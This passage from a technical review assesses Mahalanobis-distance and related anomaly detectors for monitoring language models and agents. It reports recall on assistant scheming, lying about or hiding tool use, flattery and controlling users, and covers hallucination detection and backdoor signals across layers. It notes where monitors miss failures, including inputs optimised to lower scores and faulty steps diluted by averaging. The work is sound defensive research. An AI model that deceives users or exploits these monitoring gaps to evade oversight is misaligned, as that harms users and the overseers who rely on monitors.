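| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% |
| Hiding the use of a tool | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% |
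| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% |
| Controlling the user | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% |
| Average of these seven | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% |
| Harmless Swahili (false alarms) | 0.0% | 10.9% | 98.4% |

The published averages are higher (38.8%, 43.1% and 44.8%) because they include the familiar unsafe conversations, and each of the three monitors caught about 91% of those. Using both additions raised the published average to 45.7%. The Mahalanobis distance improved recall on all six models tested and beat perplexity on five.

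The gain from the distance depended heavily on the threshold. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, average recall rose from 44.1% to 56.3%, but at 0.5% it rose only from 33.7% to 34.9%. At 1%, the distance reached 43.1% in this comparison, level with perplexity, but 44.8% in the main results, so its lead over perplexity on this model is uncertain. Recall on a fixed collection of jailbreaks may also overstate the protection, because attackers can optimise inputs to lower a monitor's score.

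The last row shows how strongly the distance depends on language. Feng and colleagues machine-translated safe conversations into Swahili, and the monitor flagged nearly all of them, but fewer than one in ten of the conversations in which the assistant deceived the user about its tools. Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the reference set cut the false alarm rate on Swahili to 7.6% and left average recall unchanged. That recall was measured on the original failure sets, so it doesn't show whether the wider reference set would hide harmful behaviour in Swahili.

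The misses on tools and code are harder to explain. On another model, Qwen2.5 32B, Feng and colleagues plotted the activations along the directions of highest variance. Familiar conversations lay mostly along one line, from safe to unsafe. The tool and code conversations lay well away from it, yet recall on them was below 4%. The distance sums over thousands of directions, so a shift in only a few may change it too little to detect. The rule for choosing the multiplier may also have given the distance too little weight. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations because they tested the distance only in combination with a guard model.

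*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) uses the class-conditional Mahalanobis distance, with safe and unsafe prompts as the two classes, and flags a prompt as unfamiliar only if it is far from both. A flag therefore means that the safety classifier may be unreliable for that prompt, not that the prompt is harmful.

### Unfamiliar topics and wrong answers

Mahalanobis distance can detect harmful text well when it differs from harmless text in content. *Trust The Typical* (2026) compares embeddings of 10,000 safe texts and 2,000 toxic ones. Accounting for covariance raised the AUROC from 0.733 with Euclidean distance to 0.944 with Mahalanobis distance. Toxic texts probably share vocabulary and subjects that safe ones lack, which makes them easier to detect than polite but false answers.

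In an earlier study, *Beyond fine-tuning*, Salimbeni, Craighero and colleagues (2024) tested both kinds of task on the same model, Llama 2 7B fine-tuned on medical exam questions. They applied the Mahalanobis distance to its last-layer activations. The distance separated law and computer science questions from medical ones almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 0.999 and 0.997, but did worse than chance on related subjects, with 0.428 for clinical knowledge and 0.312 for anatomy.

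They then used the distance for *selective answering*, in which a system withholds answers that are likely to be wrong. On the medical questions, the distance separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of only 0.528. The entropy of the model's answer, a simple measure of its uncertainty, scored 0.554, and combining the two gave 0.582. On unfamiliar subjects, the distance scored 0.510. It could identify a law question almost every time, but it was almost no help in predicting whether the model would answer it correctly.

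Choosing a reference set is a further problem in hallucination detection. In *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026) point out that the natural choice, the model's training data, is often secret and always enormous, and that a small sample could easily be biased. They tested a score that subtracts a mean from the activations and measures how well the result aligns with the weights for the predicted token. Like the Mahalanobis distance, this score requires an estimate of the mean.

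On commonsense questions answered by Llama 3.2 3B, the score had an AUROC of 0.628 when it used a mean estimated from sample questions, about the same as perplexity (0.632). It reached 0.661 with a mean derived from the model's weights. The Mahalanobis distance would also need a covariance matrix, which is much harder to estimate than a mean.

Detectors that use plain distances between embeddings have not done much better. *Hallucination Detection* (Ricco, Cima and Di Pietro, 2025) reports 66% accuracy for one configuration of such a detector. The higher figures for HSAD, the Fourier method applied across layers, came from a classifier trained on labelled hallucinations.

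### Agents whose individual steps look normal

An agent can fail even if each of its steps looks normal on its own. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) studied this in *OOD-RL-Bench* with an agent trained to land a simulated spacecraft, whose state is described by eight numbers, including its position, speed and tilt. They fitted eight detectors to 30 normal flights, then introduced nine kinds of fault a third of the way through new flights.

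Some scores drift upwards during a normal flight, which can make a detector look good at finding late faults. Mittag and colleagues therefore compared each score after the fault with the score at the same step of a fault-free flight. Under this comparison, one detector that had looked strong fell to an AUROC of 0.539. The table shows five of the eight detectors. The delay is the average number of steps before an alert, and a fault that the detector never flagged counts as the maximum of 334 steps.

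| Detector | Mean AUROC | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in predicting the next state | 0.874 | 272 |
| Time-series features | 0.839 | 49 |
| Density estimate | 0.730 | 163 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 109 |
| Cumulative sum | 0.495 | 146 |

The Mahalanobis distance ranked sixth of eight detectors on AUROC, but its score depended on the fault. When the observed states jumped to a new range, it reached 0.981 and raised the alarm immediately. When an engine was stuck, it reached 0.889. When a fault replaced each observation with one from a few steps earlier, every recorded state was still normal, so detectors that judge each state separately had no abnormal state to detect. The best detector on this fault checked whether each state followed from the previous state and action, and it reached only 0.697.

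The time-series detector did better overall because it summarises a moving window of states with features such as slopes and autocorrelations. An operator could score these features with a Mahalanobis distance, as in the combined detectors for time series. Earlier work did little to reveal the problem. In the Atari experiments of Zhang and colleagues, the anomalies were random noise, deliberately altered frames and screens from other games, all of which change the appearance of a single state.

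Language-model agents take a varying number of steps, and the simplest way to get one vector per run is to average the step embeddings. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) tried this with an agent's planned steps. Three standard outlier detectors, none of them based on the Mahalanobis distance, all had F₁ scores below 0.70, because a few faulty steps barely changed the average. *AP-OOD* (2026) describes the same weakness for the Mahalanobis distance on averaged token embeddings. If normal and anomalous sequences have the same average, the distance doesn't distinguish them, however different their tokens are.

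Naagarajan and Streif avoided this dilution in their customer-service tests by scoring each run by its most unusual step. But with this method, longer runs have more chances to trigger a false alarm, as do spectra with many frequencies. An operator can correct the overall false-alarm rate by setting the threshold on whole runs, but most false alarms would still come from long runs.

### No standard layer or model

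An operator also has to choose which activations to measure, and the choice can determine whether the detector works. In Feng and colleagues' tests, the detector reached its published average recall of 44.8% only with the guard model's activations at the last token of the conversation. Averaging the activations over all tokens gave 39.3%, barely above the 38.8% of the guard model alone. Using last-token activations from the original model, before its safety training, gave 39.4%. Feng and colleagues suggest that the last token works best because the guard model learns to make its safety judgement there.

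Salimbeni and colleagues found an even larger effect. They had fine-tuned their model with LoRA, which trains small added matrices while the original weights stay fixed. Measuring the distance on the outputs of some of those matrices, instead of at the last layer, raised the AUROC for anatomy questions from 0.312 to 0.733. The AUROC for wrong medical answers hardly changed, from 0.528 to 0.531.

The best layer also varies by task. Johnston and colleagues' distance did better on Mistral at layer 25 than on average over layers for multiplication (1.000 versus 0.857) and sentence inference (0.726 versus 0.549), but worse for the science task. Choosing a layer by its results requires labelled anomalies, and a layer chosen for one kind of failure may not work for another.

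*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar problem with *backdoors*, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. The signal appeared in the middle layers of Llama 3, the middle to late layers of Qwen and the late layers of Gemma 2. The method therefore monitors every layer instead of picking one, although layers without a signal still add noise. It measures the change in activations from each layer to the next, scores each change by a Mahalanobis distance with a diagonal covariance matrix, and combines the scores using Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage.

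A change of model can also change which failures occur. *MAADBench* (2026), a benchmark for systems of several cooperating agents, found that the share of anomalous planning steps ranged from almost none to about 40%, depending on the underlying language model. Anomaly rates for tool use were high for every model, at roughly 27% to 39%. An operator who replaces the model therefore needs a new reference set and new examples of failures to test the detector on.
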